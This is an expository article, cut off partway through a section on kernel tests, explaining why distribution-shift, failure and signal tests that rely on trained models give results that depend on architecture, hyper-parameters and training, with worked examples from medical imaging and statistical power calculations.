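# Model dependence of distribution-shift and failure tests: why results should be rechecked across hyper-parameters and architectures

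## What shift tests, failure tests and signal tests measure

Many statistical tests in machine learning use a trained model to make their measurements, so the model's design and training limit what the tests can detect. Engineers run these tests to learn whether new data differ from old data, whether a deployed model has started to fail, or whether some input helps predict a quantity of interest.

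Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to pick out mammograms that need a closer look, and then replaces its mammography machine. Its engineers test a batch of new scans against stored scans from the old machine and find no significant difference. The scans may be alike in every way that matters, or they may differ in ways that the model inside the test was too simple or too poorly trained to detect. The engineers can't tell which from the test result alone.

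Changes of equipment affect such systems. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on British screening data. The system flagged 6.3% of women for recall when the images came from one Hologic machine, and 10.9% when they came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen. New hardware or a software update moves the classifier's scores up or down. The classifier may still rank suspicious scans above healthy ones, but a recall threshold set on the old scores now flags too many or too few scans.

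Comparing the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses would show whether it still works, but those diagnoses arrive late. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women in their historical data had cancer. They had no such outcomes when they ran the system on live data, so they monitored the recall rate instead. A test that needs no diagnoses is therefore attractive. A negative result is attractive too, because it can avoid laborious re-validation. In digital pathology, for example, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that requires comprehensive re-validation.

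### Kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a scan, and *y* its label, such as cancer or no cancer. A distribution describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. Let P be the distribution that data came from before, with probabilities *p*, and Q the distribution they come from now, with probabilities *q*. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the two restricted forms of shift that most of the literature assumes. Under covariate shift, *q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x)*, so the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. For example, a screening service might begin to invite older women, whose breast tissue looks different on average, while the same image still implies the same chance of cancer. Under label shift, *q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y)*, so cancer might become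 more or less common, but scans of women with cancer and scans of women without it would each look as they did before. Practitioners call a change in *p(y | x)* itself concept drift.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classes a new scanner as covariate shift. That is usually reasonable, but it assumes that the relation between the recorded input and the label stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, where a broken database join records many active users as having no activity. The users have not changed, but a recorded zero now goes with a lower risk of leaving than it used to, so the relation has changed. A scanner that blurred the tiny calcium deposits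 found in some early cancers could have the same effect on mammograms, because a clean-looking image would be weaker evidence that there is no cancer.

Distribution shift is a property of a collection of data and may not be visible in any single item. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe a system that its makers validated on a mixed population but a hospital uses mostly on one subgroup. The proportions of the subgroups have changed, but every new image resembles some image in the old data, so a search for outliers finds nothing. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) separates sample-level detection, which scores inputs one at a time, from window-level detection, which compares a whole batch with reference data. Shift tests are a form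 of window-level detection.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarms and power

The null hypothesis of a statistical test is the claim that the analyst tries to reject. For a shift test, it is "P = Q". *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The analyst chooses a significance level α, often 0.05, and then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the samples differ. The analyst then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

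Suppose the hospital's engineers train a detector to guess which of two machines took a scan. They test it on 100 further scans, choosing the machine for each by coin toss, and it guesses correctly 58 times. If the two machines produce identically distributed scans, the detector can do no better than chance, and the probability of 58 or more correct guesses equals that of 58 or more heads in 100 tosses, which is 0.067. This is the p-value, so at α = 0.05 the engineers do not reject the hypothesis that the distributions are identical. With 59 correct guesses, the p-value would have been 0.044 and they would have rejected it.

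The false alarm rate is the probability that a test comes out positive when there is no difference. Here it is 4.4%, the chance of 59 or more heads. Power is the probability that the test comes out positive when there is a difference, and it depends on the detector. If the machines do differ and the detector identifies the right one 55% of the time in the long run, it will reach 59 correct guesses in only about 24% of repetitions. A better detector, right 65% of the time on the same scans, will reach 59 in about 91% of repetitions, with the same false alarm rate.

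The p-value also depends on assumptions other than the null hypothesis. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that its calculation takes every assumption of the analysis as true, including those about how people collected the data and chose which results to present. For example, a standard mammogram yields four images of the same woman, and engineers who counted these as four independent scans would overstate their evidence and raise false alarms too often.

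### Why "not rejected" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.067 means that 58 correct guesses would not be very surprising if the machines were alike, but the same is true under many other hypotheses. The 90% confidence interval, which is the range of long-run accuracies that fit the data reasonably well, is about 50% to 66%. The engineers' result is therefore compatible with a detector that does no better than chance and with one that is right about two-thirds of the time.

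Statisticians have complained for decades about people treating a failure to reject the null hypothesis as evidence that it is true. Some of the confusion comes from wording. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write that a test "accepts" the null hypothesis, and add in a footnote that they mean only that it fails to reject it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, uses a similar shortcut. It describes training a classifier to separate old data from new and says that an "AUC near 0.5 suggests no shift". AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random new item a higher score than a random old one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC near 0.5 therefore suggests only that this particular classifier could not find a shift.

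An equivalence test can provide evidence that any effect is too small to matter. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, illustrates this with an invented study of heart rates in walking and rutting deer, in which a difference of less than 10 beats per minute would not matter. The usual test of "no difference" gives p = 0.245, which is inconclusive. The equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a difference of 10 beats per minute or more in either direction. P-values of 0.003 and 0.01 for the two directions rule out such a difference. If the second p-value is 0.437 instead, the data cannot rule it out in one direction, and Halsey advises collecting more data.

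The hospital's engineers could use this method too. With enough scans, they might show that their detector's long-run accuracy is below 55%. That would be much more informative than a failure to reject the null hypothesis, but it would apply only to that detector, and another model might still separate the scans more accurately.

### What the model does in each kind of test

In a shift test, the model either tells samples apart itself or prepares the data for a simpler statistical test. The first approach is called the classifier two-sample test, and the detector that guesses the machine is an example. In the second, a network reduces each scan to a short list of numbers, and the analyst compares the lists. Rabanser and colleagues point out that any such reduction can hide a shift. Many inputs map to the same output, so the inputs can shift while the distribution of outputs stays fixed. They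 guessed that this would be very rare unless someone engineered it, but that is open to doubt when the reduction comes from a model trained for another purpose. Training a network to find tumours does not reward it for keeping the traces a scanner leaves on an image, and may reward it for discarding them.

A failure test checks whether a deployed model has begun to perform worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, want an alarm only if the inputs have shifted and the given model also performs worse on them. A shift test alone can't show that a model has failed, because many shifts do no damage, and whether a shift is harmful can depend on the model.

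Failure tests usually use additional models to test the deployed one. Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, generates many alternative versions of the deployed model's last layer. On batches of old data, it records how often the most divergent version disagrees with the deployed model's predictions. It then computes the same figure on new data and raises an alarm if the figure exceeds a high quantile of the old ones. The alternatives tend to agree with the original because they vary only in the last layer, so Nguyen and colleagues add randomness to the alternatives' predictions through an adjustable "temperature". Although the test is about the deployed model, whoever builds the monitor chooses the alternatives and their temperature, and a different choice could change whether the alarm is raised.

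A signal test uses a model to extract information. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from neuroscience, where researchers want to know whether a brain region responds differently to voices and to other sounds. They train a classifier to predict the type of sound from activity in the region. If its accuracy is clearly higher than the accuracy they get after shuffling the labels, they conclude that the region encodes the distinction. Statistically, this closely resembles a shift test, with "voice" and "other sound" in place of "old" and "new".

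Signal tests also ask about single features, and there the gap between the question and the instrument is easy to write down. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a feature *s* as

ψ = V(f₀) − V(f₀,ₛ),

where V measures how well a function predicts the label, f₀ is the best possible function of all the features, and f₀,ₛ is the best possible function that ignores *s*. No algorithm appears in this definition. To estimate ψ, however, an analyst must put trained models in place of the two ideal functions. If training fails to exploit the feature, the estimate can come out near zero for a feature of great value. How much of the information in an input is usable likewise depends on which predictors are allowed to use it.

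### Capacity, hyper-parameters and seeds

An architecture is the layout of a model's computations, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. One of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's detectors has a single hidden layer of 20 units, while Rabanser and colleagues use ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. The architecture determines the model class, which is the set of functions the model could compute under some setting of its weights. Capacity is the richness of that set.

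Hyper-parameters control how training picks one function from the class. They include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the strength of regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and the length of training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained their network for 100 passes through the data. Rabanser and colleagues allowed up to 200, in batches of 128 images, with a rule for stopping early. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. There is no reason to prefer one seed to another, but changing the seed may be enough to turn 58 correct guesses into 59.

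A constructed example shows why it matters to distinguish the model class from the result of training. Each scan has a brightness and a contrast, and each of these is either high (+1) or low (−1). The two always match on the old machine and always differ on the new one, and all four combinations are equally common overall. Each feature alone has the same distribution on both machines, but a detector that multiplies brightness by contrast identifies the machine every time.

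Now restrict the detector to a straight line through the plane of brightness and contrast. No line separates the machines perfectly. The best one cuts off a single corner and is right for 75% of scans. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit such a line, does not find it. The four corners pull equally in opposite directions, the fitted weights are all zero, and every scan gets even odds, which is no better than guessing. So

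accuracy of the trained detector ≤ best accuracy in its model class ≤ best accuracy of any function,

and the three values here are 50%, 75% and 100%. More capacity would close the gap on the right. The gap on the left comes from training, and a larger architecture need not close it: a severe regularisation penalty can push even a very flexible network towards a constant answer. Flexible models also tend to need more training data, which leaves fewer scans for the test itself.

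Chance also affects the left side. Rosenblatt and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of one trained predictor from the accuracy of the learning algorithm, meaning the average over all the data sets it might have received. A single run of a test uses only one predictor. If training uses a random seed, the average should cover seeds too.

### The thesis

The result of any of these tests depends on the trained model used, and so on that model's architecture, hyper-parameters, training data and seed. A claim about the data should therefore be rechecked with other models before anyone relies on it.

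How much rechecking a claim needs depends on what the claim covers. "This classifier still works on the new scans" is about one deployed model, so rechecking it means keeping that classifier and varying the parts of the monitor, such as D3M's alternative versions and their temperature. "The new scanner is harmless" covers every classifier the hospital might run, and evidence from one of them is weak support. In the opening example, the engineers can report that a particular detector, trained in a stated way on a stated number of scans, did not separate the two machines at the 5% level. They would need results from other detectors before writing that the scans are alike.

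## Why a negative result says less than a positive one

If the hospital's detector had made one more correct guess, the engineers would have rejected the hypothesis that the two machines produce identically distributed scans. A critic could not have dismissed that rejection on the grounds that the detector was crude, but the same criticism would invalidate a conclusion of "no difference". This asymmetry comes from how the classifier two-sample test uses its detector.

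### Why a poor detector does not cause false alarms

Lopez-Paz and Oquab build the test in five steps:

1. Label each item from the old sample 0 and each item from the new sample 1, with equal numbers of both.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compute the p-value of that accuracy, and reject "P = Q" if it is below the significance level.

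The last step requires the null distribution, which is the distribution of the accuracy when P = Q. Call the trained classifier *f*. A held-out item is equally likely to come from either sample, so the probability that *f* labels it correctly is

½ P(*f* = 0) + ½ Q(*f* = 1).

If P = Q, this equals ½ P(*f* = 0) + ½ P(*f* = 1), which is ½ because *f* always outputs 0 or 1. This holds for every *f*, so an excellent image network and a program that ignores the scan and guesses at random are both right half the time. The engineers' coin-toss calculation of the p-value therefore works for any detector. With a large number *n* of held-out items, the accuracy is close to normally distributed with mean ½ and variance 1/(4*n*).

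All this assumes that the held-out items play no part in training. A flexible network can memorise which machine took each training scan, and would then score close to 100% on those scans even if the machines were identical. With separate data, Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2016) prove in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* that a permutation test keeps the false alarm rate at or below α for any classifier, sample size and number of dimensions. In the faster of their two procedures, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels of the held-out items, records the same classifier's accuracy each time, and rejects the null hypothesis if the accuracy on the real labels ranks high enough among the shuffled results.

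*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, April 2026) separates the two properties explicitly. It tests whether the probabilities that a classifier assigns to labels match the true ones. Chen and Lei take inputs with their true labels, make a second sample by giving the same inputs random labels drawn from the classifier's probabilities, and train another classifier, the "distinguisher", to tell the two samples apart. Their proof that the test is valid, meaning that its false alarm rate is at most α in large samples, does not require the distinguisher to reach any minimum quality. It does require that the distinguisher's scores vary enough from item to item and, in the version that rotates which part of the data is held out, that replacing one training example barely changes the distinguisher. In simulations with no difference to find, 500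 at each of three sample sizes, the test's two versions raised false alarms in 3.6% to 5.4% of runs, against a nominal 5%.

The protection covers the detector, but not every model a test may contain. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) addresses the harder problem of testing whether labels depend on inputs in the same way in two populations whose inputs also differ. It shows that after a suitable reweighting of the items, any classifier again has an accuracy of ½ under the null hypothesis. But the weights come from another model, and the theory requires that model's estimates to converge quickly to the true weights.

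### What a poor detector costs

Now suppose that P and Q differ and that the trained detector is right with probability ½ + ε. Theorem 1 of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives the approximate power:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

Here *n* is the number of held-out items, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 at the 5% level). The formula follows because the test rejects when the held-out accuracy exceeds ½ + *z*/(2√*n*), and that accuracy has mean ½ + ε and standard deviation √((¼ − ε²)/*n*).

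With 200 held-out items, the threshold is 55.8%. A detector that is right 55% of the time usually falls short of it. Its power is 0.41, the standard normal CDF at (0.05 × 14.14 − 0.822)/0.497 ≈ −0.23.

| Detector's long-run accuracy | Power with 200 held-out items | Held-out items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.14 | about 3,900 |
| 55% | 0.41 | about 620 |
| 60% | 0.89 | about 153 |

(An exact binomial test demands 113 correct answers out of 200, where the approximation demands 112, so its power is a few percentage points lower.)

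Since ε multiplies √*n*, a detector with a fifth of the advantage over chance needs about 25 times as many items to reach the same power. Moving data from testing to training can therefore raise the power, if the detector's accuracy improves enough to make up for the smaller test set. Suppose the engineers have 400 held-out scans and a detector with 55% accuracy, which gives a power of 0.64. If moving 200 of those scans to the training set raises the accuracy to 60%, the power rises to 0.89. If the accuracy rises only to 56%, the power falls to 0.52.

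When ε is zero, the formula reduces to Φ(−*z*), which is α for every *n*. More held-out data can make up for a weak detector, but not for one exactly at chance.

### Four points and three detectors

A detector can perform at chance even when the two distributions do not overlap. In the earlier example of brightness and contrast, each scan is a point (*x*₁, *x*₂). Suppose P is uniform on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Q is uniform on (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, well known because the simplest neural networks cannot learn it. *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter, recounts that funding agencies took a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert as evidence that neural networks in general were a dead end.

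Logistic regression computes a score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and guesses P when the score is positive. Define a point's margin as the score if the point belongs to P, and as minus the score if it belongs to Q, so that a positive margin means a correct guess. The margins are:

- (1, 1): *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*
- (−1, −1): −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b*
- (1, −1): −*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *b*
- (−1, 1): *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *b*

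They add up to zero whatever the weights are, so they can't all be positive. No straight line therefore classifies all four points correctly, and the most any line can get right is 75%.

The same sum explains why logistic regression does not reach 75%. Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)), a convex function of the margin. Because the four margins have a mean of zero, this average is at least the function's value at zero, which is log 2, or 0.693. It equals log 2 only if all four margins are zero, which requires *w*₁ = *w*₂ = *b* = 0. The line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1 gets three points right, but its margins are 1, −3, 1 and 1, so its average loss is 0.997, higher than the loss with all three parameters at zero.

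In a real training set the four corners would not occur equally often, so the fitted weights would be small but not zero. The detector would then be right on the over-represented corners. If the training set held equal numbers of scans from each machine, these would normally be one corner of P and one corner of Q, so the accuracy would still be 50%.

A two-level decision tree that splits on *x*₁ and then on *x*₂ gives each corner its own answer and is always right. Training can still fail to find this tree, because the first split alone does nothing to separate P from Q. A tree-growing program that requires an immediate gain from every split would stop before making the first one.

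The power of the test therefore depends heavily on the model. With the tree, the test needs only five held-out scans, because five correct answers in a row have a probability of 1/32 under the null hypothesis. With the best line, it needs about 23 for 80% power. With logistic regression, its power is 5% for any number of scans, the same as its false alarm rate.

Anyone can find the best line for four points in a plane by trial and error, but scans have thousands of pixel values, and in high dimensions the search becomes intractable. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) notes that even approximating the error of the best linear separator is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient method that works in every case. Practitioners therefore minimise a convex loss instead, as logistic regression does. *Minimizing The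 Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David and Loker, 2012) finds that the hinge loss, which is zero for margins above 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1, offers essentially the best guarantee of any convex loss. Yet on the four points, the 75% line and the zero weights both have an average hinge loss of exactly 1, so even this loss gives no reason to choose the better detector.

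### A distance that depends on the classifier

The 2006 paper also supplies a scale on which to express the two failures. For a given model class, the distance between P and Q is

2(1 − 2 × minimum error),

where the minimum is over all classifiers in the class, and the error is the proportion of items that a classifier assigns to the wrong distribution. The distance is 0 if the best classifier in the class is at chance and 2 if it is perfect. For the four points, the distance is 2 for two-level trees and 2(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 1 for straight lines. Putting the error of the trained logistic regression into the formula gives 0. The drop from 2 to 1 comes from the model class, and the drop from 1 to 0 comes from training. Since the distance is four times the ε in the power formula, it translates directly into power.

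Ben-David and colleagues estimated this distance between two collections of text, financial news and biomedical abstracts, using half a million words from each. With the original representation, which had about three million yes-or-no features per word, a linear classifier gave a distance of 1.796, which corresponds to an error of about 5%. After a random projection reduced each word to 200 numbers, the distance between the same texts was 0.223, or an error of about 44%. With 200 independent held-out items, the first classifier would detect the difference almost every time and the second slightly less than half the time.

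No distinguisher's long-run accuracy can exceed that of the ideal one, so a trained distinguisher can only understate how far apart two distributions are. Chen and Lei account for this by reporting a lower confidence bound on the separation between a classifier's probabilities and the true ones, measured as the ideal distinguisher's AUC minus 0.5. They prove that a trained distinguisher's AUC falls short of the ideal by at most twice the average error in its estimate of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an item is under one distribution than under the other. In one simulation, only five of 200 features mattered, and a distinguisher designed to find a few important features had clearly more statistical power than two general-purpose ones.

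A lower bound is easy to misread as an estimate. Chen and Lei compared two classifiers that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Both were 95% accurate, but the lower bound on the separation was 0.12 for the random forest and only 0.014 for XGBoost. Chen and Lei conclude that XGBoost fits the data better. They may well be right, but the distinguisher was also an XGBoost model, and it may have missed the same patterns as the XGBoost classifier. Another kind of distinguisher might have found a larger separation.

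### The argument, premise by premise

1. If P = Q, a detector trained on separate data is right half the time, so the test rejects with probability at most α, however good or bad the detector is.
2. If P ≠ Q, the probability of rejection depends on the trained detector's long-run accuracy and on the number of held-out items.
3. That accuracy can be close to 50% even when P and Q are easy to tell apart, either because the model class contains nothing better or because training did not find it.
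4. Analysts do not usually know how accurate their detector would be if P and Q differed.

It follows that a failure to reject supports only the claim "no difference visible to this trained detector at this sample size".

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Suppose the engineers knew that their detector would be right 60% of the time if the machines differed. With 200 held-out scans, a negative result would have a probability of 0.95 if the machines were alike and 0.11 if they differed, so it would favour "alike" by a factor of about 8. If the detector would be right only 52% of the time, those probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.86, a factor of 1.1, and someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of a difference at about 48%. So a negative result can be good evidence, but only for someone who knows independently what the detector can find.

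### No test is sensitive to everything

The obvious remedy would be a test with good power against every kind of difference. Classical statistics rules this out. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, studies tests of whether a sample comes from one specified distribution, and notes that the large-sample theory of two-sample tests leads to the same mathematical model. In that model a difference has a size, *K*, and a direction, which is roughly the kind of difference it is, such as a higher median or a wider spread. Take any set of mutually orthogonal directions, meaning kinds of difference that do not overlap. For every test,

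the sum over these directions of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(*K*²) − 1).

At the 5% level, the best test for a particular direction would detect a difference of size *K* = 2 in that direction 64% of the time. The right-hand side is then about 2.55. A power of 0.5 in one direction contributes (0.5 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, to the left-hand side, so no test can reach a power of 0.5 in more than 12 directions. There are infinitely many directions, and in nearly all of them the test's power is barely above the false alarm rate.

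The limit is much looser for larger differences. At *K* = 3, where the best specialised test has a power of 0.91, the inequality allows up to 1,900 directions. For a fixed difference, *K* grows with the square root of the sample size, so collecting more data also loosens the limit.

Many familiar tests are also much more sensitive to some differences than to others. Janssen reports that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard all-purpose test for comparing distributions of a single variable, is mainly sensitive to changes in the median. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test compares average ranks. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab used several tests to compare a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one of the same mean and variance, this test did worst.

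Janssen's inequality also covers tests that adapt to the data, so it still limits a trained detector, which learns from the training set which direction to look in. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, adds that no adaptive test is superior overall. The architecture and training settings influence which directions a detector will pick up from a limited number of examples. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which differences their tests are most sensitive to, and to choose a test according to the priorities of the experiment.

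Kim and colleagues found that when two high-dimensional normal distributions differ only in their means, a test based on the accuracy of a standard linear classifier needs roughly 1.8 times as much data as a test designed for that problem to reach the same power (a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56). They recommend a specialised test when data are scarce or unstructured and the analyst can say what sort of difference matters. They recommend a flexible classifier for plentiful, highly structured data such as images, where it is hard to specify the difference in advance. A hospital comparing mammograms is closer to the second situation, although it may not have much data from a newly installed machine.

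### Are neural networks exempt?

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. One might therefore argue that with a large enough network, the model class contains a nearly perfect detector, so a negative result does mean that P and Q are alike.

This is right about the model class but doesn't address training. The approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but an optimiser may not find them. Logistic regression on the four points failed in this way. Larger models also don't reliably do better in practice. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant improvement when they made their detectors more flexible.

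Finite data are a further obstacle. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, explain that no one can accurately estimate the full distance between two arbitrary distributions, the one that takes every possible classifier into account, from finite samples. The distance for a restricted model class is never larger than the full distance, and it can be estimated if the class has a finite VC dimension. This is a measure of capacity, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is *v* and there are *m* items in each sample, then with 95% probability the true distance exceeds the distance measured on the samples by no more than

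4√((*v* log(2*m*) + log 40) / *m*).

For straight lines in a plane, which have a VC dimension of 3, the margin of error with 10,000 scans from each machine is about 0.23. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, it is almost 4, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 2. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions. These margins come from a worst-case bound, and networks often learn from real images much better than the bound suggests. But universal approximation does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the distance from a fixed number of scans.

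The objection holds in the limit, because Kim and colleagues prove that the test's power tends to 1 as the data grow, provided the detector's accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount. Engineers with very large samples and good grounds to believe that their training method meets this condition for every difference that matters could draw a stronger conclusion from a negative result.

### Positive results depend on the model too

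The model also influences which difference a test finds. Lopez-Paz and Oquab showed this with generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images by training a generator against a classifier that detects fakes. They trained many such networks, of varying quality, and tested the output of each against real photographs. Detectors that worked on raw pixels separated real from fake almost perfectly every time, however convincing the images looked, because they picked up faint checkerboard patterns that the generators left behind. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab instead passed all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and applied the tests to its output, the scores differed between generators and provided a way to rank them by quality.

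The pixel detectors were correct, since the fake images did have a different distribution. A rejection supports "P ≠ Q" whichever detector produced it, but a more specific claim, such as "these images look unnatural", depends on the model as much as a negative result does.

A rejection from a better detector is stronger evidence even for the bare claim that there is a difference. With 200 held-out items, a detector that would be right 60% of the time if there were a difference is about 18 times as likely to reject when there is one as when there is none. The ratio is only 2.8 for a 52% detector and 1 for the logistic regression on the four points, so a rejection from that regression would be no evidence. Analysts know only the false alarm rate in advance, and only if they chose the detector before seeing the held-out results. Trying several detectors and reporting the most favourable result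 raises that rate.

If the hospital's new machine prints its model number in the corner of every image, a detector may separate the two sets of scans perfectly from that number alone. The engineers would be right to reject "P = Q", but to find out whether breast tissue looks different on the new machine, they would have to crop out the number and rerun the test.

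## Experiments in which the detector was changed

The power formula implies that a weak detector can miss a difference that a strong one would find. Researchers have partly measured how often this happens in practice by running several detectors on the same data.

### Deeper and shallower networks on retinal images

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, used 130,576 retinal photographs from screening for diabetic eye disease. In one experiment, the old data had images of excellent, good and adequate quality, but the new data had only adequate ones. A clinic with a worse camera might cause such a shift. The shift would do some harm, because a network that grades the disease was right on 86.8% of all test images but only 84.5% of the adequate ones.

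Their detector was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained to tell old images from new. They compared its average scores on a batch of old test images and a batch of new ones, and applied a permutation test to the difference. They then replaced the ResNet-50 with an 18-layer ResNet, and separately with a shallow network of four convolutional layers. The table gives the power of each version at the 5% level.

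| Images in each batch | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four-layer network | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

With batches of 50 images, the ResNet-50 detected the shift 86% of the time and the four-layer network 22% of the time, so an analyst using the four-layer network would usually have reported no significant difference. That network did worse with 200 images than the ResNet-50 did with 30. The choice between the two ResNets mattered much less. The ResNet-18's lead at ten images is probably chance, since its figure has a margin of ±0.13. With 500 images, all three detectors found the shift every time.

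When Koch and colleagues shrank the images from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96, the ResNet-50's power to detect poor image quality with batches of 100 hardly changed, falling from 1.00 to 0.99, but its power to detect that the new data came only from women fell from 0.78 to 0.08, barely above the false alarm rate. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from these images, and the network apparently needed fine detail to do it. Engineers who had tested the 96-pixel detector only on the quality shift would not have learned that it could barely detect the shift in patient sex.

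The detector needed little training data. With batches of 100, its power to detect the quality shift was 0.95 after training on a tenth of the original training set, and 0.72 after training on 1% of it. Two other tests were a kernel test and one that compared the disease-grading network's outputs on old and new images. Their power was only 0.22 and 0.24 even with all the training data, and it fell to 0.14 and 0.03 with 1%.

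### Outputs of the same network, used in different ways

In an earlier study, Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of representing images for a shift test. The best method overall was to use a network's outputs, the same approach that did so badly on retinal quality with the grading network. They used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They created ten types of artificial shift, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class, and usually varied the proportion of images affected. The table gives the proportion of shifts that each method detected, for different numbers of new images.

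| What the test compares | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 32 principal components | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 32 outputs of an untrained network | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Label classifier's probabilities | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Label classifier's predicted class | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

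(Principal components are the weighted sums of pixels that retain as much of the variation between images as possible.)

The two rows for the label classifier use the same kind of network, trained to recognise digits or objects. One test compares the probabilities that the network assigns to all ten classes, and the other compares only the most probable class. If noise lowers the probability that the network assigns to 7 for an image of a 7, the predicted class may still be 7. With 200 images, discarding the probabilities cut the detection rate from 0.51 to 0.22, but Rabanser and colleagues also used a different statistical test for single classes, which may explain part of the drop.

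The classifier trained to tell old data from new did very badly here with few images and very well on the retinal images. This is partly because the two studies counted images differently. Rabanser and colleagues split the new images in half, so a classifier given 20 of them learned from ten. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of new images and counted only those in the test batch. The shifts also differed. Noise and rotation directly disturb a digit classifier's probabilities, but a change in the patients' sex need not change the distribution of disease grades much. When all the patients in Koch and colleagues' new data also had other eye diseases, the test based on disease grades did notably well, perhaps because those diseases affected the grades.

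### In kernel tests, the kernel is the model

Some shift tests do not seem to involve a trained model at all. The best known of these rely on a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two items are. Let *X* and *X′* be random items from P, and *Y* and *Y′* random items from Q. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each distribution to the average similarity between them:

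MMD² = E *k*(*X*, *X′*) + E *k*(*Y*, *Y′*) − 2 E *k*(*X*, *Y*).

If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. For a large family of kernels, called characteristic kernels, the MMD is positive whenever P and Q differ. But it may be so small that an analyst would need an enormous sample to detect it, and its size depends on the kernel. In the popular Gaussian kernel, similarity depends only on the distance between two items, and a hyper-parameter called the length-scale determines how fast similarity falls with distance.

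Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, show that the classifier two-sample test is very nearly a kernel test itself. Take a classifier and let *k*(*x*, *y*) be ¼ if it assigns both items to P, and 0 otherwise. If it assigns items from P to P with probability *a*, and items from Q to P with probability *b*, then

MMD² = ¼(*a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*), so MMD = ½|*a* − *b*|.

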